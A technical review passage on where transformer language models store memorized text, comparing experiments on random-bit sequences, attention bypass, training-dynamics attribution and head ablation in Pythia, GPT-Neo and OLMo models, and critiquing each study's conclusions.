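Nguyen and colleagues tested longer sequences, using random bits to avoid the complications of language. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits and drew each one with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the list, so the tenth sequence occurred a tenth as often as the first. They trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 and models with a single attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network.

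A sequence counted as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, given the correct preceding bits each time. Perfect accuracy is impossible because about 24 of the sequences share any given first 12 bits, so those bits don't identify the sequence. The test is still more lenient than the prefix test for text.

To find where the sequences were stored, the researchers trained one-layer models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, the models predicted the second set well but had forgotten the first. The researchers then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch to the second set. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance.

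The final model had lost the first set, and swapping in the older feed-forward weights brought some of it back, so those weights must hold information about it. The result also shows that attention, after 40,000 steps on different data, still passes on information in a form that the older feed-forward weights can partly use.

This result does not show that the feed-forward weights hold everything. The paper's text describes the hybrid's accuracy only as "above chance", which means above 50% for a random bit. The researchers don't claim that the hybrid reached the 90% needed for a sequence to count as memorized. The attention weights may have held the missing part of the memory. Or the feed-forward weights may have held all of it, but the later attention weights no longer encoded the prefix exactly as before. The opposite hybrid, with the old attention weights and the new feed-forward weights,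 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

*MLPs are Hebbians*, a 2026 study of how transformers store facts, lends some support to the second explanation. The paper describes editing facts in a transformer by swapping out its feed-forward layer. It notes that attention always sends this layer a noisy version of the key under which a fact is stored, so retrieval works only if the layer can tolerate the noise. In the hybrid of Nguyen and colleagues, changes in the attention weights could have added more noise than the old feed-forward weights could tolerate.

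### What attention passes on

Nguyen and colleagues also examined what information each part of the one-layer models passes on. Every 1,000 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 new sequences and recorded the outputs of the attention layer and the feed-forward network at 25 positions. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the sequence from these outputs, a task where guessing would be right once in 1,000 times.

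The classifiers identified the sequence from the attention outputs more than 80% of the time early in training, and they continued to improve. Their accuracy on the feed-forward outputs leveled off well below 50% and later declined. The researchers attribute this to the feed-forward network's task, which is to predict the next bit and doesn't require preserving the identity of the sequence.

The model had never trained on the sequences in this test, so attention is not recognizing memorized text. Its output identifies a sequence because it carries enough information about the prompt. That output is like an address calculated from the prompt, and only the feed-forward weights determine whether anything is stored there. Because the test used only unseen sequences, the low accuracy from the feed-forward outputs also provides no evidence about which sequences those weights store.

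The heads build this address by reading mostly from fixed positions. For example, a head that always reads bits 5 and 12 sends the same information to the feed-forward network whether the model has read 40 bits or 80, so the network can identify the sequence the same way at both points. Otherwise, the network might have to learn to recognize each sequence separately at every position.

Models with attention disabled could not learn the sequences at all, but models with Dong and colleagues' random attention patterns still reached 67% accuracy. Memorization seems to require at least that attention move information between positions. Learning which information to move makes memorization more efficient.

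### Why practice speeds up later memorizing

In both the 12-layer and the one-layer models, accuracy fell to chance when the researchers switched to a new set of sequences, but then rose much faster than it had at the start of training. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorized some sequences after a single presentation. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorization, meaning that memorizing many sequences makes a model better at memorizing new ones, even when the sequences have no pattern in common.

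The effect also appears within the first set. The number of presentations needed to memorize the sequence of rank $k$ fell roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.7 in the 12-layer models and 0.85 in the one-layer models. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the list needed about a fifth as many presentations. Rare sequences needed fewer because most of their presentations came later in training, when the model had had more practice. The sequences themselves were no easier, since all were random.

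From this, the researchers estimated how quickly the memorization rate grows. Let $r(t)$ be the number of bits that the model memorizes about a sequence each time it occurs, at step $t$, and suppose that $r(t)$ grows as $t^{\beta}$. The total of this rate up to step $t$, written $R(t)$, then grows as $t^{\beta+1}$. A sequence that occurs with probability $p_k$ reaches the threshold at step $\tau_k$, when the model has memorized all $N = 100$ bits:

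$$p_k\,R(\tau_k) \approx N, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{\rho - \alpha}$$

The exponent $\rho$ describes how quickly frequency falls with rank, and is 1 in this experiment. The formula gives a $\beta$ of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the rate by about 5 for the 12-layer models and 50 for the one-layer models. The one-layer estimate is very uncertain because $\alpha$ is close to 1. An $\alpha$ of 0.80 instead of 0.85 would lower $\beta$ from 5.7 to 4. Larger models have about the same exponents but continue to improve further down the list.

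The optimizer could explain part of the improvement within the first set, because it scales each update relative to the size of recent gradients. Once the model has memorized the common sequences, their gradients are small, so a rare sequence may cause a larger change in the weights. The experiment with the new set is better evidence of a lasting skill, because after the switch even the common sequences are unfamiliar.

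#### Learning the address before the contents

The improvement probably comes from what the attention heads learned on earlier sequences. In a new model, the heads must learn to give different sequences clearly different addresses, while the feed-forward weights learn which bits belong to each address. While the addresses are still similar, learning one sequence can easily disturb what the model has learned about another. By the time the new set arrives, the heads already produce distinct addresses, so the model mainly has to learn new contents.

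To test this, Nguyen and colleagues saved copies of the one-layer models throughout training. They froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences, for up to 1,000 steps. Copies whose attention outputs identified sequences more accurately learned the new sequences better.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since both abilities improve with training and could do so for separate reasons. Each copy also kept its existing feed-forward weights, which may have learned a general method for turning addresses into bits. Resetting those weights before the test would show how much of the benefit comes from attention alone.

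#### A model with a separate memory

The researchers then built a much simpler system in which the two jobs are separate by design. Its memory is a list of complete sequences. The system compresses the bits it has read into a short query, compresses each stored sequence into a key of the same length, and compares them:

$$\hat{\varphi} = A(n)\,\zeta_{0:n}, \qquad \varphi_\mu = B\chi_\mu, \qquad \pi_\mu = \frac{e^{\eta\,\hat{\varphi}\cdot\varphi_\mu}}{\sum_{\mu'} e^{\eta\,\hat{\varphi}\cdot\varphi_{\mu'}}}$$

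Here $\zeta_{0:n}$ is the $n$ bits read so far and $\chi_\mu$ is a stored sequence. The matrix $A(n)$ acts as the attention heads, and $B$ produces the keys. $\pi_\mu$ is the probability that the system is reading stored sequence $\mu$, and $\eta$ determines how strongly the system favors the best match. To predict the next bit, the system adds up the probabilities of all stored sequences that have a 1 in that position. If three stored sequences have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third continue with a 1, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.8.

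Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. New sequences go straight into the 3,000-entry list and push out the oldest. With 50 sequences added at each step, nothing from the old set remains 60 steps after a switch. Accuracy still recovered faster than it had risen at the start, especially with more heads, so the benefit must come from what $A$ and $B$ had learned. In another version, the researchers trained $A$ and $B$ to retrieve the correct stored sequence, then froze them at the switch. Accuracy on the new set was about as high as on the old one.

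More heads allow a longer query, which distinguishes more sequences. In this account, larger transformers memorize faster because their attention layers can pass more information to the feed-forward layers. The simple system shows that a reusable address and a separate store are enough to produce the effect, but it isn't evidence that transformers have this structure, because the researchers built it in. The system also adds each sequence to a list, which is easier than gradually adjusting weights that already store other sequences.

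### Does the same division apply to prose?

The random sequences always start at the first position, so a head can learn to read bit 12 of every sequence. The newsletter form that GPT-Neo 125M recites can appear anywhere in a document, so a head that always read the twelfth token would get a different word each time. Reciting such forms requires heads that locate useful words by their content or by their distance from the current token. The book excerpts of Xu and colleagues are closer to the random sequences, since they always began at the start of the context window, and recall depended heavily on their opening words.

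Experiments with random bits also leave out ordinary prediction. A language model's feed-forward layers have to store general knowledge of language as well as memorized passages, and these experiments can't show how the two interact.

Another difference is that Nguyen and colleagues ran the weight swap and the classifier tests only on one-layer models, where attention acts once, before the feed-forward network. In a deeper model, attention heads can read what earlier feed-forward layers have retrieved. The heads' value matrices may also store some of the text, as Nichani and colleagues proved possible for facts.

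In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues provide some evidence that recitation in larger models trained on prose depends on feed-forward weights. They divided the feed-forward matrices of OLMo 2 7B into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss rises when a component changes. Curvature is high for components that many texts rely on and, on average, low for those that matter to only a few passages.

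Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from feed-forward matrices, which strongly suppressed the recitation of 48-token continuations without needing a list of memorized passages. The edit also made the model worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from information in the prompt. Because they edited only feed-forward matrices, the experiment can't show how much editing attention weights would have mattered.

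*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* compares attention and feed-forward layers in Pythia models. The researchers measured how closely the weight change from training on a passage matched the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that passage. In Pythia 1B, the match for memorized passages was closest in the feed-forward layers, where it was about twice as close as for unmemorized passages. But most of the individual weights whose removal ended recitation were in attention layers.

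Both findings fit Nguyen and colleagues' proposal that the feed-forward layers hold the text and attention provides the address. In that case, damaging a few attention weights could make the text unreachable without erasing it. But the match was also much closer for memorized passages in the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers. This difference would be hard to explain if attention only supplied general-purpose addresses, so the attention weights probably encode something about individual passages as well.

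## Why do some studies point to low layers and others to high layers?

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Some looked for the weights that learn a passage and found them mostly in the lower layers. Others looked for a part of the network needed for recitation but not for other tasks, and found it near the output. Both answers could be true of the same model. The studies also used different kinds of memorized text, which explains some of the conflict but probably not all of it.

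*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) provides the main evidence for the upper layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the lower layers. The table compares these two papers with four other studies.

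| Researchers | Models | What they measured | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Gradients on memorized text | Lower |
| Huang, Yang and Potts | Pythia 160M | Whether a model that never saw the passage can do each layer's work | 1, 3 and 4 of 12, counted from zero |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 160M to 6.9B | Effect of training on each passage | Lower |
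| Chen and colleagues | Pythia 12B, OLMo 2 13B | Change in the recitation after removing one head | Lower to middle |
| Menta and colleagues | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 1.3B to 12B | Recitation and general ability after bypassing attention | Last quarter |
| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B to 12B | Attention patterns typical of memorized text | Lower for some passages, last for others |

### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

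Menta and colleagues tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models. For each family, they collected 15,000 training passages, and the models could recite more than 90% of them exactly. The GPT-Neo passages had a 150-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and the Pythia passages had a prefix and a continuation of 32 tokens each.

Setting a whole attention layer's output to zero can make a model write gibberish, so the researchers instead made every token attend only to itself. This sets $a_{t,t}$ to 1 and all other attention weights to 0, so each head outputs $W_O v_t$. The layer still adds something to the residual stream, but it no longer moves information between positions. The researchers did this to all the heads in one layer, measured recitation and general ability, and repeated the test on the next layer.

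In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing attention in a single layer in the last quarter greatly reduced recitation. Scores hardly changed on five benchmarks, which included science questions, everyday physical reasoning and perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The other five models showed the same pattern, but a single late layer mattered less in larger models.

The researchers conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization, while the earlier layers are crucial for general ability. The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow from the results, because bypassing attention in an early layer also stopped nearly all recitation. That bypass reduced benchmark accuracy to chance too, so it reveals little about memory in particular. When the researchers bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter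 they chose, so the late layers stand out only because other tasks can do without them.

The benchmarks are also a loose test of general ability. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rate the correct answer above a few others, so changes in probability that would ruin a 50-token recitation may not change its answer. After the researchers bypassed the first layer, GPT-Neo 1.3B sometimes scored well even though it could no longer write coherent text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a better control, and it rose only slightly when they bypassed late layers.

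They also counted the share of correct tokens in each continuation, which is meant to be less strict than requiring an exact match. But this measure compares the two texts position by position, so if the altered model inserts one extra word and then returns to the passage, every later token is shifted and most count as wrong.

#### What the theorems bound

Menta and colleagues support their experiment with two theorems about the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. The first covers a single layer:

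$$\lVert v_{\mathrm{IA}} - v \rVert \;\le\; (1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\,(1 - \alpha) + \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{IA}} - \epsilon \rVert$$

Here $v$ is the layer's output with normal attention and $v_{\mathrm{IA}}$ is its output with the bypass. The matrix $W$ approximates the feed-forward layer, and the $\epsilon$ terms are the errors of that approximation. $M$ is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's vector, and $\alpha$ is the attention weight that the last token normally gives itself. The bypass therefore changes little if the last token already attends mostly to itself. If $\lVert W \rVert$ is 0.5, $M$ is 10 and the approximation is exact, the output can move by at most 1.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, but by up to 12 when $\alpha$ is 0.2.

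The second theorem follows the change into the next layer. If bypassing layer $L$ moves its output by $D^{L}$, then, leaving aside approximation errors, the output of layer $L+1$ moves by at most

$$(1 + \lVert W^{L+1} \rVert)\,(1 + \alpha^{L+1})\,\lVert D^{L} \rVert$$

The factor in front of $\lVert D^{L} \rVert$ is at least 1, so the possible change grows or stays the same with each layer above the bypass. The researchers take this to explain why early bypasses, which have more layers above them, do more damage.

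However, the upper bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the actual change. If $\lVert W \rVert$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, the factor is 2.25 per layer, so after 20 layers the bound is about 11 million times the original change. The proof also allows only the last token's vector to change, whereas the experiment bypassed attention at every position. Neither theorem distinguishes memorized text from other text. They offer a reason why early damage might spread, but they don't explain why recitation depends on late attention.

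### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The studies may also disagree because "memorized" covers several kinds of text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the passages that Pythia models recite in the 32-token test into three groups:

- **Recited** passages occur more than five times in the training data. Many are software licenses, religious texts or web-page boilerplate.
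- **Reconstructed** passages follow a repeating or counting pattern, such as "Go Go Go" or "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- **Recollected** passages are all the others, which the model recites even though they are rare and follow neither pattern.

The researchers set the threshold at six copies because the model's perplexity differed most between memorized and non-memorized passages at that count. Recited passages made up most of the memorized passages in every model, but the recollected share grew fastest with size, from 4.49% in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model.

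To test whether the groups were useful, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which passages a language model would memorize. Fitting a separate statistical model to each group gave better predictions than fitting one to all the passages or using a three-part division found by automated search. The factors that predicted memorization differed between the groups. In the recollected group, passages with rare tokens were less likely to be memorized, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models use rare words to look up a passage.

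These groups depend on the text and the number of copies, not on anything inside the network, so two groups could involve the same mechanism.

### The illusion of learning a passage from one exposure

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* gives good reason to doubt that recollected passages show a model can memorize text after seeing it only a few times. Huang, Yang and Potts searched about 10 million training texts for a 16-token extract from each of 2,500 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized. They found that 94% of the passages occurred at least once in every 5 million texts, or about 20 times in the full training set. They then examined the remaining 6%, about 150 passages, by hand.

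| Type of rare passage | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template whose variable part is usually in the prompt | 54% | Code that defines one function after another, reusing the same name |
| Variant of a common text | 21% | A psalm with verse numbers in the text |
| Pattern that the prompt establishes | 17% | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
| Common phrases combined by a rule in the prompt | 8% | A list that spells out medical abbreviations |

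In some cases, the exact search had missed near-identical copies. In others, such as the list of liver enzymes described earlier, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce the text or something very close to it.

Pythia 6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens in the direct test of a single exposure, and even that probably overstates what happens in normal training. The experiment used a learning rate about twice the normal one and batches of at most 128 texts instead of 1,024, so the inserted passage had an unusually strong effect on the weights. Learning from one exposure is possible in principle, since one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on random bits eventually did it. But there is little evidence that Pythia models do it with ordinary passages.

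### Guess or recall?

Dentan and colleagues tested whether the three groups correspond to different patterns of attention. For a 64-token passage, each head produces a triangular grid of attention weights from each token to itself and to earlier tokens. They merged each layer's grids into one, taking either the largest or the average weight at each position, and trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's group from the stack of merged grids. These networks suit attention grids because they can recognize a pattern anywhere in an image, and moving a phrase within a passage also moves its pattern in the grid.

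They compared 54 ways of grouping the passages. Each grouping's score was the lowest F1 among its groups, so one badly defined group gave the whole grouping a low score. The table shows five of the groupings, all of which also include non-memorized text as a group.

| Groups of memorized text | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|
| Recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7 |
| At most 50 copies, code, all others | 72.8 |
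| More than five copies, all others | 80.8 |
| Reconstructed, all others | 87.7 |
| Guessed, recalled | 89.0 |

The older scheme did worst on recollected passages. The classifiers identified 67% of them correctly but mistook 18% for reconstructed and 9% for recited. One recollected passage was a software build file with five copies. Each line in the file repeats the previous one with small changes. The file doesn't fit the strict definition of a template, but its attention grid shows the same diagonal stripes as a reconstructed passage's.

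The best grouping, which Dentan and colleagues recommend, has a broader category for such text. It counts a memorized passage as guessed if the passage follows a template or if its continuation shares at least roughly half of its word sequences with its prefix, and it counts all other memorized passages as recalled. Their example of a recalled passage comes from a news article about the Germanwings pilot, with 783 copies in the training data.

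The gap between 64.7 and 89.0 exaggerates the benefit of the new category, because random guessing is right more often when there are fewer groups. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100, the older scheme scores about 53 and the new one about 84, which is still a large difference. But merging the recited and recollected passages while keeping the old definition of a template gives an F1 of 87.7, so most of the improvement comes from no longer separating passages by number of copies.

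Dentan and colleagues conclude that many copies make memorization more likely but don't create a different mechanism. But in their full results, classifiers could separate passages with more than five copies from rarer ones with an F1 of at least 80.8. This may be only because the rarer group contains more templates, but the number of copies could also affect attention.

#### Where guessed and recalled passages differ

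To find the layers that distinguish the groups, the researchers traced each classifier's decision back to the attention weights that supported the correct group but not the others. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the weights typical of guessed passages were mostly in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6, and linked tokens to similar text in the prefix. The weights typical of recalled passages peaked in the last layer, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. The middle layers were more typical of non-memorized text.

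This suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Stoehr and colleagues used data that contained a lot of code, so their methods would have picked out the lower layers. Menta and colleagues could bypass the last layers with little loss in performance because models rely more on the middle layers for ordinary text.

This evidence is indirect, because the classifiers show only where attention differs between groups, which may not be where the network finds the next word. If guessed, recalled and ordinary text all relied equally on a layer, that layer might not stand out. The grids also leave out the feed-forward layers, which probably hold much of the memorized text. If a middle feed-forward layer retrieved a passage, this would affect the classifiers only if it changed the attention patterns in higher layers.

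Memorized words become highly predictable well before the last layer, so attention there might partly result from recall rather than cause it.

The bypass experiment by Menta and colleagues also poses a problem for this explanation. It did not separate guessed from recalled passages. About three-quarters of the text that Chen and colleagues found Pythia models had memorized was code or other highly structured text, and if the passages in the bypass experiment were similar, many were probably guessable. Yet bypassing a late layer greatly reduced recitation, at least in the smaller models, which would be surprising if guessed text depended only on the lower layers. Applying the bypass to guessed and recalled passages separately would test this directly.

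### Following a passage through training

Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text, and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorization. They selected 128 passages for each Pythia model: 32 recited, 32 recollected, and 64 that the model had not memorized, half of them common and half rare. They then took copies of each model saved at different stages of training and studied how training on each passage would affect them. The figures below are for Pythia 1B.

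Their method divides the change in a passage's loss during one training step into contributions from each training example:

$$\mathcal{I} = -\,\lVert \Phi \rVert \; \lVert u \rVert \; \cos(\Phi, u)$$

The vector $u$ is that example's contribution to the weight update, with its sign reversed because training subtracts $u$ from the weights. $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. A negative $\mathcal{I}$ means that the example made the passage easier to predict. The effect is large if the passage's loss is sensitive to the weights, the update is large, and the two vectors point in similar directions. For example, if the vectors have lengths of 2 and 0.01, a cosine of 0.35 between them lowers the loss by 0.007, and a cosine of 0.18 lowers it by about half as much.

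#### Learning and forgetting

Self-alignment is the cosine when the training example is the passage itself. With plain gradient descent and very small steps, it would be 1. Here it is lower, mainly because the optimizer scales each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients.

For most of training, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for non-memorized ones. For the same sensitivity and update size, training on a recited passage therefore improved the model's prediction of that passage about twice as much as training on a non-memorized passage did. Self-alignment was highest in the lower layers, where memorized passages were also most sensitive to weight changes.

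Other training data can undo this learning. From step 256 onward, updates from other texts tended to make recited passages less predictable, mainly through layers 0 to 3. Weight decay, a rule that slightly shrinks the weights at every step, had a similar effect. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see these passages repeatedly to reverse these effects. The forgetting was weaker in larger models.

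For recollected passages, other training data had an average effect close to zero. The researchers suggest that the model stores these passages in a way that other training hardly disturbs, so it needs few exposures to keep them. But they counted only exact copies of each continuation, and some recollected passages could be variants of common texts, like the psalm with verse numbers. Training on the other versions would then strengthen the model's memory of these passages and offset some of the forgetting.

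The model's loss on memorized passages had separated from its loss on non-memorized passages less than 1% of the way through training, by step 256 for recited text and step 1,000 for recollected text. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the memorized tokens.

The researchers tested whether their measurements helped predict which of the 128 passages the final model would memorize. At step 10,000, a classifier that used only the current loss was right 84.4% of the time, and adding the measurements raised this to 90.6%. In Pythia 6.9B, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

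#### Removing the influential weights

The researchers stopped nearly all recitation by zeroing the most influential weights, even when they ranked the weights early in training. With a ranking from the first 2,000 steps, they had to zero 0.02% of the weights outside the embeddings, ten times the share needed with later rankings. The smaller interventions raised the loss on non-memorized text by less than 0.1, so they did less general damage than removing the most important attention head.

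Most of the selected weights were in the lower attention and feed-forward layers. This result is stronger evidence than the alignment scores alone, because it shows that recitation in the finished model depends on weights that were influential early in training. It doesn't show that the upper layers are unnecessary. Testing that would have required zeroing an equal number of the highest-ranked weights in the upper layers and comparing the results.

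The embeddings are an example of why high scores need this kind of check. Much of the measured learning took place in the embeddings, but zeroing their highest-ranked weights damaged ordinary prediction as well as recitation. The researchers conclude that these weights had changed a lot during training but were not specific to memorization. Some of the high scores in the lower layers could be misleading for the same reason.

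### Different texts, methods or stages?

The difference in methods is the best-supported explanation, because Chen and colleagues and Menta and colleagues both altered attention in the same model, Pythia 12B, and came to different conclusions. Chen and colleagues replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recitation changed. (Their printed formula counts the tokens that stayed the same, which must be an error, since it would give the highest scores to heads that make no difference.) For each type of text, such as code or legal documents, they identified the most important 20% of heads. The heads that were important across types were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, and their number fell steadily toward the output.

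Chen and colleagues did not check whether removing a head also harmed other abilities, so the heads they found may be important for all text. Menta and colleagues looked for layers that matter for recitation but not for other tasks. Suppose bypassing layer 5 lowers recitation from 100% to 0% and benchmark accuracy from 70% to 30%, while bypassing layer 30 lowers recitation to 40% and benchmark accuracy to 69%. Layer 5 would matter more for recitation, but layer 30 would be the better place to block it because benchmark accuracy would barely fall.

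The kind of text also matters, though not necessarily in the way Dentan and colleagues propose. In Pythia 12B, the sets of important heads for two passages of the same type overlapped by 68% on average, but the overlap for two different types of text was only 15%, barely above the 11% expected by chance. Only about two of the model's 1,440 heads were among the most important for more than 90% of the types. Studies that use different mixtures of text are therefore likely to find different heads. But this doesn't show that guessed text relies on low layers and recalled text on high ones, and the results for passages without code or repetition are evidence against such a clear division.

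Differences between models may contribute to the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that important heads were distributed across the layers in much the same way in all sizes of Pythia, but differently in other model families. OLMo 2 13B, for example, also had a number of them in the later layers. Much of the evidence for the lower layers comes from models with at most 1 billion weights, while the bypass experiments used models with at least 1.3 billion.

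Finally, low and high layers may carry out different stages of the same process. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare a recitation and late ones turn it into probabilities. They add that shared heads in the early-to-middle layers begin the retrieval, and more specialized heads then supply information about the particular kind of text. This sequence resembles the two phases that Haviv and colleagues described for idioms. A staged process would also explain why recitation failed when Menta and colleagues bypassed any quarter of the network.

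However, general damage could explain that failure just as well, and nearly every computation in a transformer passes through all the layers in order. The account is informative only if the lower layers contain information about particular passages while the upper layers process all text in much the same way. The experiment by Huang, Yang and Potts partly supports this, since the layers hardest to replace with those of a model without the memory were all in the lower half of Pythia 160M. But Pythia 160M has only 12 layers, and the test measured a single next token.
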